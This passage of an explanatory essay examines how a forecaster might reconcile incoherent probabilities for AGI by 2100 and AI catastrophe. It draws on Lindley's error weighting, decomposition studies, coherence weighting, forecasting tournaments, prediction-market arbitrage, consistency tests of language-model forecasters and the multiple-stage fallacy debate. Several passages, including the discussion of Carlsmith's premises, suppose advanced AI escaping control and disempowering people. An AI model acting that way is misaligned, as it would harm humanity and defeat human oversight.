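She can avoid this problem by working with her original answers. Lindley and colleagues consider a person who gives a probability of 0.40 to developing cancer, 0.70 to dying of it if he develops it, and 0.35 to dying of cancer. The product of the first two is 0.28. If all three answers have the same variance, the product has only about 0.65 times that variance (0.40² + 0.70²), because multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks an error. So the product should get more weight than the direct answer, and averaging the two with weights inversely proportional to their variances gives 0.31.

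AGI stands to catastrophe in the example as developing cancer stands to dying of it. The variance of the forecaster's calculated 0.20 is approximately

0.25² × (variance of the timeline probability) + 0.80² × (variance of the conditional probability)

If her three answers are equally reliable, this comes to 0.70 times the variance of her direct estimate, and the weighted average is about 14 per cent. Squared distance gave 10 per cent, but it assumes equal errors in the outcomes rather than in her answers.

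If the standard errors are 0.10 for the timeline and conditional probabilities and 0.02 for the direct estimate, the result is 5.8 per cent. If they are 0.05 for the first two and 0.10 for the direct estimate, it is 17.8 per cent.

An error of 0.10 in her timeline probability changes the calculated figure by 0.025, while the same error in her conditional probability changes it by 0.08. So even when she trusts both equally, most of the correction falls on the conditional probability. If all her estimates are equally reliable, the conditional probability drops from 0.25 to about 0.18, and the timeline probability only from 0.80 to 0.78.

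Her direct estimate may also share errors with the calculation, since she has the same facts about AI in mind both times. In another of Lindley and colleagues' examples, someone gives an energy crisis a probability of 0.7 directly and 0.65 by calculation. The combined figure is 0.67 whether the errors are independent or the answers have correlations of 0.5 with one another, but its variance is a third of a single answer's in the first case and two-thirds in the second. Someone who cross-checks her own credences can therefore easily overestimate how much the check has improved them.

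### Who supplies the standard errors?

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory gives no guidance on how to remove an inconsistency. He wrote that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others and give up the unsure ones, but he knew of no way to make that distinction less vague.

To find out how reliable each credence was, Lindley and colleagues asked the person who gave it. One person's credences in the five possible causes of his own death added up to 0.83. If the credences were equally reliable, each would rise by 0.034 to bring the total to 1. The researchers asked him for a range around every answer and treated the width of the range as proportional to the standard error.

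Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, suggest asking how far a person's answer would shift if they thought about it longer, and adjusting it only slightly if it would barely move. This test is less convincing for a forecaster who has publicly defended a credence of 0.05, because she may simply be attached to it.

The error estimates can also be incoherent, and correcting them would require further error estimates, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the investigator is coherent. They do not think this absurd, because a fallible person with pencil and paper can often find and repair her own inconsistencies. But they admit that nobody had yet shown that laypeople or experts could supply the required judgements for realistic problems.

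Disagreement between experts offers another way to estimate error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. An expert who used only her own range would therefore leave out about half of the variance. However, doubling every variance leaves each estimate's share of the shortfall unchanged. Disagreement would affect the correction only if it were larger, relative to her own uncertainty, on some questions than on others.

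### Direct and decomposed estimates

Research on judgement could help if it showed that one way of reaching a probability is generally more reliable than another. Brown and Lindley report that some decision analysts take this for granted and let a figure from a complex model override a direct judgement. They describe a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in 1977. He could multiply the result of an extensive study from March 1976 by the growth since then, or divide a reliable count for one part of Poland by that area's share of the total. Different decompositions gave him quite different probabilities for the same number, so someone who prefers decomposed estimates still has to say which decomposition she prefers.

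Experiments support decomposition only in certain conditions. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but otherwise it often made estimates worse. The experimenters could look up the correct answers, so the result is only suggestive for the probability of a single unprecedented event. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin studied probability distributions and found little sign that decomposition made them more accurate.

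Relative judgements may work better. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) cites evidence that people's probabilities are more accurate when they are calculated from judgements of how much likelier one event is than another. The forecaster could ask how many times as likely AGI without catastrophe is as AGI with it. Her 0.25 implies that it is three times as likely, while her 0.05, with AGI at 0.80, implies that it is fifteen times as likely.

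The way a question describes an event also affects people's estimates. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked some people for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent. Tversky and Koehler explained that unpacking an event into its parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had considered more vivid.

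Unpacking brought the total closer to the truth for natural deaths, since they make up about nine in ten American deaths. But when people unpacked unnatural deaths, the total rose from 32 to 53 per cent, further from the truth. So the finding predicts that the forecaster's credences in two routes to catastrophe, 0.12 and 0.08, will add up to more than her direct estimate, but it doesn't show whether the sum or the direct estimate is closer to the truth.

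Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose a different explanation, in which people estimate a probability by counting remembered or imagined cases and misread each case with a small probability d. On average, someone whose underlying credence is P then states

(1 − 2d)P + d

This pulls every answer towards one half. The estimate for each part of an event includes its own d, so the estimates for three parts add up to 2d more than the estimate for the whole. A d of 0.075 would produce the 15-point gap for natural deaths.

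The two explanations imply opposite errors in the forecaster's direct estimate of 0.05. If people overlook possibilities when they judge an event as a whole, her estimate is probably too low. If the cause is random misreading, small estimates tend to be too high. With d at 0.03, a stated 0.05 would come from an underlying credence of about 0.02, and the incoherence would be worse than it looks. Random misreading also violates the assumption that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so she would have to remove the bias before dividing the shortfall.

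### Weighting people by their coherence

Other research uses incoherence to decide whom to trust. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) addressed how to average expert forecasts that are incoherent or incomplete. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues gave less weight to forecasters whose answers to related questions were inconsistent with each other.

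Their experiments involved 58 psychology students and 60 topics. For each topic, the students gave probabilities to four related statements. For example, one set stated that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw the related statements far apart, and 28 saw them together.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers along with those of 2,858 people who had calculated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle. They moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set and measured the distance. One of their formulas then gives a person the weight

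e^(−β × distance)

where e is about 2.718 and β controls how heavily incoherence counts. The forecaster's three credences are √0.0075, or 0.087, from the nearest coherent set. With β at 10, her weight would be 0.42, compared with 1 for a coherent person.

Across many combinations of formula, β and group size, weighting reduced the average error by at most 21.4 per cent for the general-knowledge questions and 38.0 per cent for the turtles, compared with a plain average of the same corrected answers. The 21.4 per cent reduction came from groups of 100, which the researchers formed by drawing repeatedly from the same 30 students.

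Collins and colleagues suggest different reasons for the gain in each task. People could calculate the answers to the turtle questions with Bayes' theorem, so the reasoning that made their answers coherent also made them correct. In the general-knowledge task, students who knew that Armstrong was first answered all four questions coherently without trying. The weights worked better when the related statements were far apart, because students could not easily make their answers match on purpose.

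Neither explanation helps much with AI catastrophe, because nobody can calculate the answer from given figures or knows it as a fact. Coherence may also have other causes. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 0.50 to everything, which made them perfectly coherent and badly wrong. In large groups, the most severe weightings gave such people so much influence that accuracy fell. Coherence on one general-knowledge topic did little to predict accuracy on another.

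These methods rank people, but the forecaster needs to rank three of her own estimates. A low weight would lead an organisation to discount her 0.80, her 0.25 and her 0.05 equally.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Track records could provide estimates of a forecaster's error that don't depend on her own opinion of her accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that people who have been highly accurate in geopolitical tournaments tend to remain so. For AI, the best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

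| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

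Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent tests, because they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarterly set of problems, about five years earlier than the median forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

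Other forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue growth, and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public.

The forecaster could take this record as a reason to raise her timeline probability. If she raised it from 0.80 to 0.90, her calculated catastrophe probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.225, further from her direct estimate. But a benchmark score is much narrower than AGI, and the record concerns the part of her calculation whose errors matter least. Her 0.25 depends on how often advanced AI escapes control and what happens afterwards, and the record covers neither.

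One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views about long-term risks. So far they do not. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the questions, so their overall records give little reason to prefer either the experts' higher estimates of AI risk or the superforecasters' lower ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

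Short-run questions may also reward forecasters for always predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or things that change slowly. A forecaster who always expects little change can build an excellent record that reveals nothing about how well she judges a rare disaster.

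Waiting for more evidence is a slow way to find out which credence is wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.05 and another gives it 0.20, and each assumes the same risk every year from 2026. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99.3 per cent likely on the lower estimate and 97.0 per cent likely on the higher, so they would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.02. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculate that it will take decades to millennia to establish whether probabilistic forecasts of US presidential elections are reliable, even though those elections produce a result every four years.

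Past long-range forecasts do not supply the missing evidence about reliability. When Luke Muehlhauser examined them for Open Philanthropy in 2019, he found that forecasters had rarely stated their confidence as a number. Most of the forecasts also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell how difficult the predictions had been.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent probability and domain experts 9 per cent. If he does, the forecaster will have a reason to trust the experts more about timelines, but she will still have to estimate for herself how far off her 0.25 and her 0.05 are likely to be.

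## Linked prediction markets and which price moves

Track records are little help in judging how far to trust each of the forecaster's numbers, but a market might show which one is wrong. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so many people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20 per cent. Someone who knows that a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, and the trades push it towards the right value. But a trader who knows nothing about the events can also profit when prices contradict one another, and those trades move prices too.

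### Buying every outcome

Suppose a platform runs a separate yes-or-no market on each of the forecaster's three outcomes, and the "yes" prices equal her credences of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.05. A trader can buy one "yes" share in each market for a total of 85 cents and gain 15 cents whatever happens, as the bookmaker did with his tickets. Economists call this arbitrage.

If the "yes" prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by buying one "no" share in each outcome. At "yes" prices of $0.60, $0.60 and $0.05, the three "no" shares cost $0.40, $0.40 and $0.95, or $1.75 in all. Two of the outcomes will not happen, so the trader receives $2.

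A trader can also lock in a profit if the platform lists the forecaster's original questions. The market on catastrophe given AGI would then be conditional, with all money returned if AGI never arrives. The trader buys one catastrophe share for 5 cents, sells one conditional share for 25 cents and sells a quarter of an AGI share for 20 cents, which leaves him with 40 cents. If AGI never arrives, he returns the 25 cents from the conditional share and keeps 15. If AGI arrives, he owes 25 cents on the quarter share and again keeps 15. A catastrophe doesn't change his profit, because the dollar he receives on the catastrophe share covers the dollar he owes on the conditional share.

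The trader's profit on each further set of shares shrinks as his trades move the prices, and it reaches zero when the prices are coherent. How far each price has moved by then depends on how easily trades move it.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

On many platforms people trade with one another, but some use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known design, the logarithmic market scoring rule. In a yes-or-no market, the program keeps count of the "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) it has sold, and calculates a cost function:

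C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which his purchase raises C. The price of "yes" is the cost of a tiny additional share:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The log-odds of this price are (y − n)/b, so buying s "yes" shares adds s/b to the log-odds, whatever the starting price. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) uses the same relation to calculate how many shares are needed to move a price from one level to another.

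When the liquidity parameter b is 100, buying ten "yes" shares moves a price from 50 to 52.5 per cent. When b is 25, the same purchase moves it to 59.9 per cent.

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ ends up with b ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not, which is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score. He therefore gains if he moves the price towards the actual outcome and loses if he moves it away. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes the market as a sequential version of a scoring rule, in which each trader improves on the previous trader's forecast.

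The operator pays for these improvements. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the operator's loss as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the true outcome's closing price to its opening price. With b at $100, a market that opens at 0.50 can cost the operator at most $69, while one that opens at 0.05 can cost $300 if the event happens. The choice of b therefore reflects how much the operator is willing to lose, and need not reflect how much anyone knows about the event.

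### The thinner market moves more

To arbitrage the forecaster's prices, the trader buys the same number of shares, s, in each of the three outcome markets and stops when the prices add up to 1. Each market's log-odds rise by s divided by its own b.

| Liquidity in the no-AGI, AGI-without-catastrophe and catastrophe markets | Shares bought in each | Final prices | Trader's sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
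| $100, $100, $100 | 32.5 | 0.257, 0.675, 0.068 | $2.46 |
| $100, $100, $25 | 21.8 | 0.237, 0.651, 0.112 | $1.72 |
| $100, $100, $400 | 35.8 | 0.263, 0.682, 0.054 | $2.70 |

When the markets have equal liquidity, the final prices match those from the log-odds correction. That correction lowered the forecaster's logarithmic penalty by about 0.025 in every outcome, which is the gain in accuracy that the dominance theorem guarantees her. The trader's guaranteed profit is the same quantity multiplied by 100.

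In the second row, the catastrophe market has a quarter of the others' liquidity and its price more than doubles. In the third, it has four times their liquidity and its price hardly changes. If its liquidity shrank towards zero, its price would approach 0.20 while the other prices stayed the same. The direct estimate would then appear to be the only one in error, only because the operator had put little money into that market.

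The calculation resembles the one that corrects the least reliable estimate most. Buying a small number of shares, s, raises a price by about p(1 − p)s/b, so a low liquidity parameter b has the same effect as a large standard error. This would justify moving the less liquid price more if liquidity tracked reliability, which it may sometimes do. Where people trade with one another, a price is hard to move when many of them will bet heavily that it is right. But people also bet heavily on popular subjects. A question about a presidential election attracts more money than one about AI alignment, regardless of how much is known about either.

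The final prices also depend on which contracts the platform lists. Suppose it offers the forecaster's original questions, sets b at $100 in each market, and refunds everyone in the conditional market if AGI never arrives. The trader's most profitable set of trades leaves the prices at 0.776 for AGI, 0.133 for catastrophe given AGI and 0.103 for catastrophe, and earns him $5.73. The opinions and liquidity are the same as in the first row of the table, but the catastrophe price ends at 10.3 per cent instead of 6.8.

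Trading can continue after the arbitrage. If someone has good reason to think the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, she can sell catastrophe shares at 6.8 cents and push the price back down. Another trader can then buy every outcome again, and this time more of the rise falls on the other two prices. Over many rounds, the catastrophe price would stay near 5 cents and the other two would adjust. A market can therefore reveal which price is wrong, but only if one of its traders already knows.

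### Market makers that prevent arbitrage

A platform can rule out such contradictions by running a single market on all three outcomes. The logarithmic rule then keeps the prices adding up to 1 after every trade. Somebody still has to choose coherent opening prices, and that person faces the same difficulty as the forecaster.

A single market becomes unmanageable when there are many events. The 2010 US men's college basketball tournament had 63 games and so 2^63 possible sets of results, about nine billion billion. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) describes a market maker that removes arbitrage by projection, using a Bregman divergence matched to its cost function. In a test on real bets from that tournament, it made the prices more accurate.

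For the forecaster's three markets, a projection of this kind would give the same final prices as the trader does. It weights each market's divergence in proportion to b, so a thin market still moves most. But the operator keeps the money that the trader would have won.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Prices on real prediction markets sometimes contradict one another. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied a year of trading on Polymarket, where people bet with a digital currency tied to the dollar. Of the 1,578 markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, 662 had prices that allowed arbitrage at least once. The researchers estimate that traders made about $40 million from such contradictions, including $2 million made by one account.

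Traders made about $10.6 million from contradictions between "yes" and "no" prices on a single question, and $29 million from those among outcomes listed together in one market. They made only about $95,000 from contradictions between separate but logically linked markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the winning margin. Questions about AGI and about AI catastrophe would normally be in separate markets, the kind from which traders made the least.

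The $29 million total is disputed. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted a profit only when they could trace how a trader had locked it in, for example by buying every outcome within ten minutes. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped trades made within about an hour and had not required traders to buy unlikely outcomes. For the same year, the stricter method gives $291,424, about 1% of their total.

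Gebele and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some contradictions last. Polymarket lets a trader immediately exchange a set of "no" shares for cash and the matching "yes" shares, but it has no such exchange for a complete set of "yes" shares, so a trader who buys one has to wait for the result. In order books from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of mispricing on the "yes" side and 36 on the "no" side. They caution that this pattern is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

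The forecaster's prices are for "yes" shares, and the result is due in 2100. Unless a catastrophe comes first, none of the three shares can pay before then. Turning 85 cents into $1 over 74 years is a return of 0.2 per cent a year. Someone who could earn 3 per cent a year elsewhere would buy the set only if it cost less than about 11 cents. So prices for the distant future could be very inconsistent without attracting arbitrageurs.

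### Betting on AGI and catastrophe

Many of the best-known AI forecasts come from sites where nobody can make the arbitrage trade. Users of Metaculus enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. If the forecasts on three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes added up to 0.85, a user could submit better ones but could not buy the outcomes at the community's prices, so no one has a financial motive to remove the contradiction. Arbitrage is possible on Manifold, but it earns only play money.

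Kalshi and Polymarket pay in real money, but a trade across linked AI questions is safe only if both questions use the same definition of AGI and the same date. The trade is also harder when the questions are on different platforms. Gebele and colleagues cite their earlier finding that equivalent claims can keep different prices on different platforms, because a trader cannot cancel a position on one against a position on the other.

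A contract on catastrophe has a deeper flaw, because the winners cannot collect if AI kills everyone. After a lesser catastrophe, the exchange might have failed, or the money might buy little.

Suppose a trader has credences of 0.20 in no AGI, 0.60 in AGI without catastrophe and 0.20 in catastrophe. She thinks a dollar won in a catastrophe would be worth, on average, 25 cents to her. She would then pay 20 cents for the no-AGI share, 60 cents for the share in AGI without catastrophe and 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 cents for the catastrophe share. These are the prices in the example, and they add up to 0.85 even though her credences are coherent. Buying all three shares would not guarantee her a profit, because the set would be worth less than $1 to her if a catastrophe happened.

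She would not sell catastrophe shares at 6 cents or at 19 cents. Someone who sells a "yes" share must usually put up the dollar they might owe, which amounts to buying a "no" share. A "no" share pays only if there is no catastrophe, so it is worth 80 cents to her, and she would buy one only when the "yes" price was above 20 cents. At any "yes" price between 5 and 20 cents she would neither buy nor sell. In a market of people like her, the price could be anywhere in that range, which includes the forecaster's direct and calculated estimates.

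### Testing language models for arbitrage

Traders can profit from arbitrage without knowing the outcome, so researchers use it to test forecasts about events years ahead. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models related questions separately and treated the answers as prices set by a logarithmic market maker with a liquidity parameter, b, of $1. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee, and counted a violation when that profit reached 1 cent, about what a trader could make from answers of 0.50 to a question and 0.60 to its negation.

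One of their ten checks tests the product rule, which the forecaster breaks. Her three answers would yield 5.7 cents on that check, so she would fail it. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed it on 41 per cent of questions taken from forecasting platforms and 66 per cent of questions written from news articles.

Models that violated the product rule less also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Some other checks were much less informative about accuracy. For example, on the news questions, models that were less consistent about negation had slightly better Brier scores.

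Paleka and colleagues then enforced consistency by having OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer a question and a related one, and replacing its answer to the first with the price that arbitrage would produce.

| Check enforced, in four rounds | Brier score on news questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence (the rule of total probability) | 0.173 |

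Enforcing a consistency check made the model more consistent on that check but did not reliably improve its forecasts. Enforcing negation also raised the average violation of the product rule from 0.062 to 0.131.

These results do not conflict with the dominance theorem, because the theorem concerns the combined penalty for a question and its negation, and the Brier scores in the table count only the original question. If a model judges negated questions less well, averaging its two answers makes its answer to the original question less accurate. Models that are consistent without help may know more, like the students who knew about Armstrong.

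Later work finds the same gap between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. In one draw, a model gave 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range and 0.8167 to a return in either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar measure the size of the contradiction by the smallest change that would remove it if every number moved by the same amount, about 0.011 each, but this doesn't show which number is wrong.

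The 15 models ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the least coherent model's contradictions were about a hundred times as large as the most coherent one's, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in the question could make incoherence ten times worse. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models handled exclusive and nested events reliably. Part of the difference may be that Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session, so a model could not see its earlier answers.

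*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts. The researchers took forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, together with the evidence and reasoning behind each one, and generated logically related questions. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent. They also trained a second language model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the score by 9.3 per cent, but by only 2.7 per cent without the reasoning.

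So the reasons behind the forecasts helped show which ones to change, much more than the numbers alone did. The same should be true of Ana and Ben, who gave identical numbers for different reasons. But an untrained language model made the forecasts perfectly consistent and 4 per cent less accurate. The second model had learned from questions with known answers, and no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

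### Interest rates and short timelines

The most ambitious version of the argument from prices uses financial markets. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) claim that short AGI timelines conflict with low interest rates. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that market prices already reflect the available information.

Their reasoning covers both good and bad outcomes. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way, lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high. A textbook formula combines the two effects:

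r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly the value of an additional dollar falls as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone expected growth of 10 per cent, the real rate would be 11 per cent.

In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI (AI that greatly accelerates growth or threatens extinction) was unlikely within those 30 to 50 years, or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

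Low interest rates conflict mostly with short AGI timelines, not with catastrophe probabilities. A 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, adds only 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate. The same chance concentrated in the next ten years adds 2.2 points. The forecaster's 0.80 for AGI by 2100 hardly conflicts with low rates, since she could expect AGI in the 2080s. Confidence in AGI by 2030 conflicts with them much more.

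Each side then says the other's number is wrong. Those who trust markets argue that bond traders risk large sums, while a forecaster who names an early date risks little. Those who trust the forecasters reply that most traders have never thought seriously about AGI. Someone who knew the traders were wrong could borrow long-term at low rates and profit when rates rise, and believers in efficient markets ask why so few people do. But the profit comes only once other traders change their minds or AGI arrives. If AGI causes extinction, it never comes, and the borrower gains only the chance to spend the money first.

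Both sides may also be wrong about the link between AI and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing": it might give people more of what they already buy, or things they cannot buy today at any price. Someone who expects to buy ten more healthy years has a reason to save, which would push rates down. People who fear a catastrophe might also save in case they survive it. Low rates could also reflect an average of a chance of explosive growth and a chance of stagnation, so traders could take AGI quite seriously without rates showing it.

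Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of future AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. In his main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent before any breakthrough, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, but not stronger evidence that the investors are correct.

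*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the original argument, adds new empirical evidence. Evidence that rates follow expected growth can support the formula, and so rule out one way of resolving the conflict, but it cannot show whether the traders' expectations or the forecasters' timelines are mistaken. Seeing which of them changes would not show this either. A forecaster can change a timeline in a moment, whereas moving the world's long-term interest rates takes far more money than the people who expect AGI soon are likely to have. Rates could therefore stay low even if those people were right and had bet everything they owned.

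## How critics argue that one particular number is at fault

A catastrophe probability calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can differ from an overall judgement. As in the dispute over interest rates, critics then blame one number or the other. Each side adds a premise beyond the disagreement itself, such as that multiplying steps makes estimates too low, and its argument is only as good as the evidence for that premise.

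### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which together give about 1.6 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate how a list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. By the time he wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 per cent.

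Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, blames three habits, the most important of which is poor conditioning. The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their estimates. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that railway workers will strike for a whole week. A commuter who gives her train a 50 per cent chance of running each day, and multiplies the five probabilities, gets 3 per cent for all five days. But if the train runs on Monday, there is no strike, so the right answer is close to 50 per cent.

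People also avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give a chain of ten stages at most 35 per cent, even if every stage is practically certain. A motivated sceptic can always list more stages. Finally, people forget that an event may happen by other routes that skip some of the listed stages. Yudkowsky did not think this last habit had much effect on Silver's forecast.

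Silver's case is evidence of poor conditioning, but the gap between 25 and 74 per cent exaggerates it. By 2016 traders knew how Trump had passed the earlier stages and what the polls showed, whereas Silver, writing in 2015, could only imagine that Trump had somehow passed them. Yudkowsky suggests about 90 and 80 per cent for the last two stages. With those figures and his own 50 per cent for each of the first four, Silver would have reached 4.5 per cent, so Trump would still have been a long shot. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy.

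### Soares and Carlsmith on six premises

Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, made the same charge about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He pointed out that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 per cent, which pushes the answer for n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six. The probabilities of the six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiply to about 5 per cent, between those two figures, and Soares worried that this answer came mostly from the method.

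A careful estimate could also come out at 5 per cent, so the figure is weak evidence of a mistake. Changing the number of steps is a better test. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three premises, which also gives about 5 per cent, although Soares's account implies that it should have given more. But Carlsmith may have picked figures for the short version that matched the long one. Soares also tried both versions. His quick estimates were 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six, a drop he had predicted. These are one person's guesses, but if they are typical, the number of steps explains a small part of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent.

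Omitted routes do not explain much of the gap either. Carlsmith considered cases in which developers release dangerous systems by accident, build them out of scientific curiosity, or mishandle alignment even though it is easy. He doubted that these made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

Most of the disagreement must therefore concern the steps themselves, and Soares had a more specific criticism of these. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to do something like $1 trillion of damage, and his fifth requires them to disempower nearly everyone. Soares argued that few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. In that case, most futures that satisfy the fourth premise also satisfy the fifth, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth is too low. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about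 revising it. Raising it to 80 per cent would double the product of his probabilities to about 10 per cent.

Soares's reason for changing the 40 per cent is a claim about how quickly AI becomes that dangerous. The claim may be wrong, but it would be just as good or bad a reason if nobody had ever made a direct estimate. His argument from 1 in 2ⁿ, by contrast, would apply equally to a six-step argument on any subject.

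### In defence of breaking things down

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had explained in a footnote that each probability assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. He had left out other routes to success because the obvious alternative, reviving the frozen body itself, had a chance below 0.1 per cent. He accepted one criticism, that he had listed so many kinds of "other" failure that they totalled 75 per cent. He had since corrected this, but Yudkowsky still regarded the new version as a trick.

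One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can refer either to the mistakes people make in multi-stage estimates or to the mere use of stages. Applying the name to an estimate therefore shows only that it multiplies probabilities across stages, unless the critic also identifies a specific mistake.

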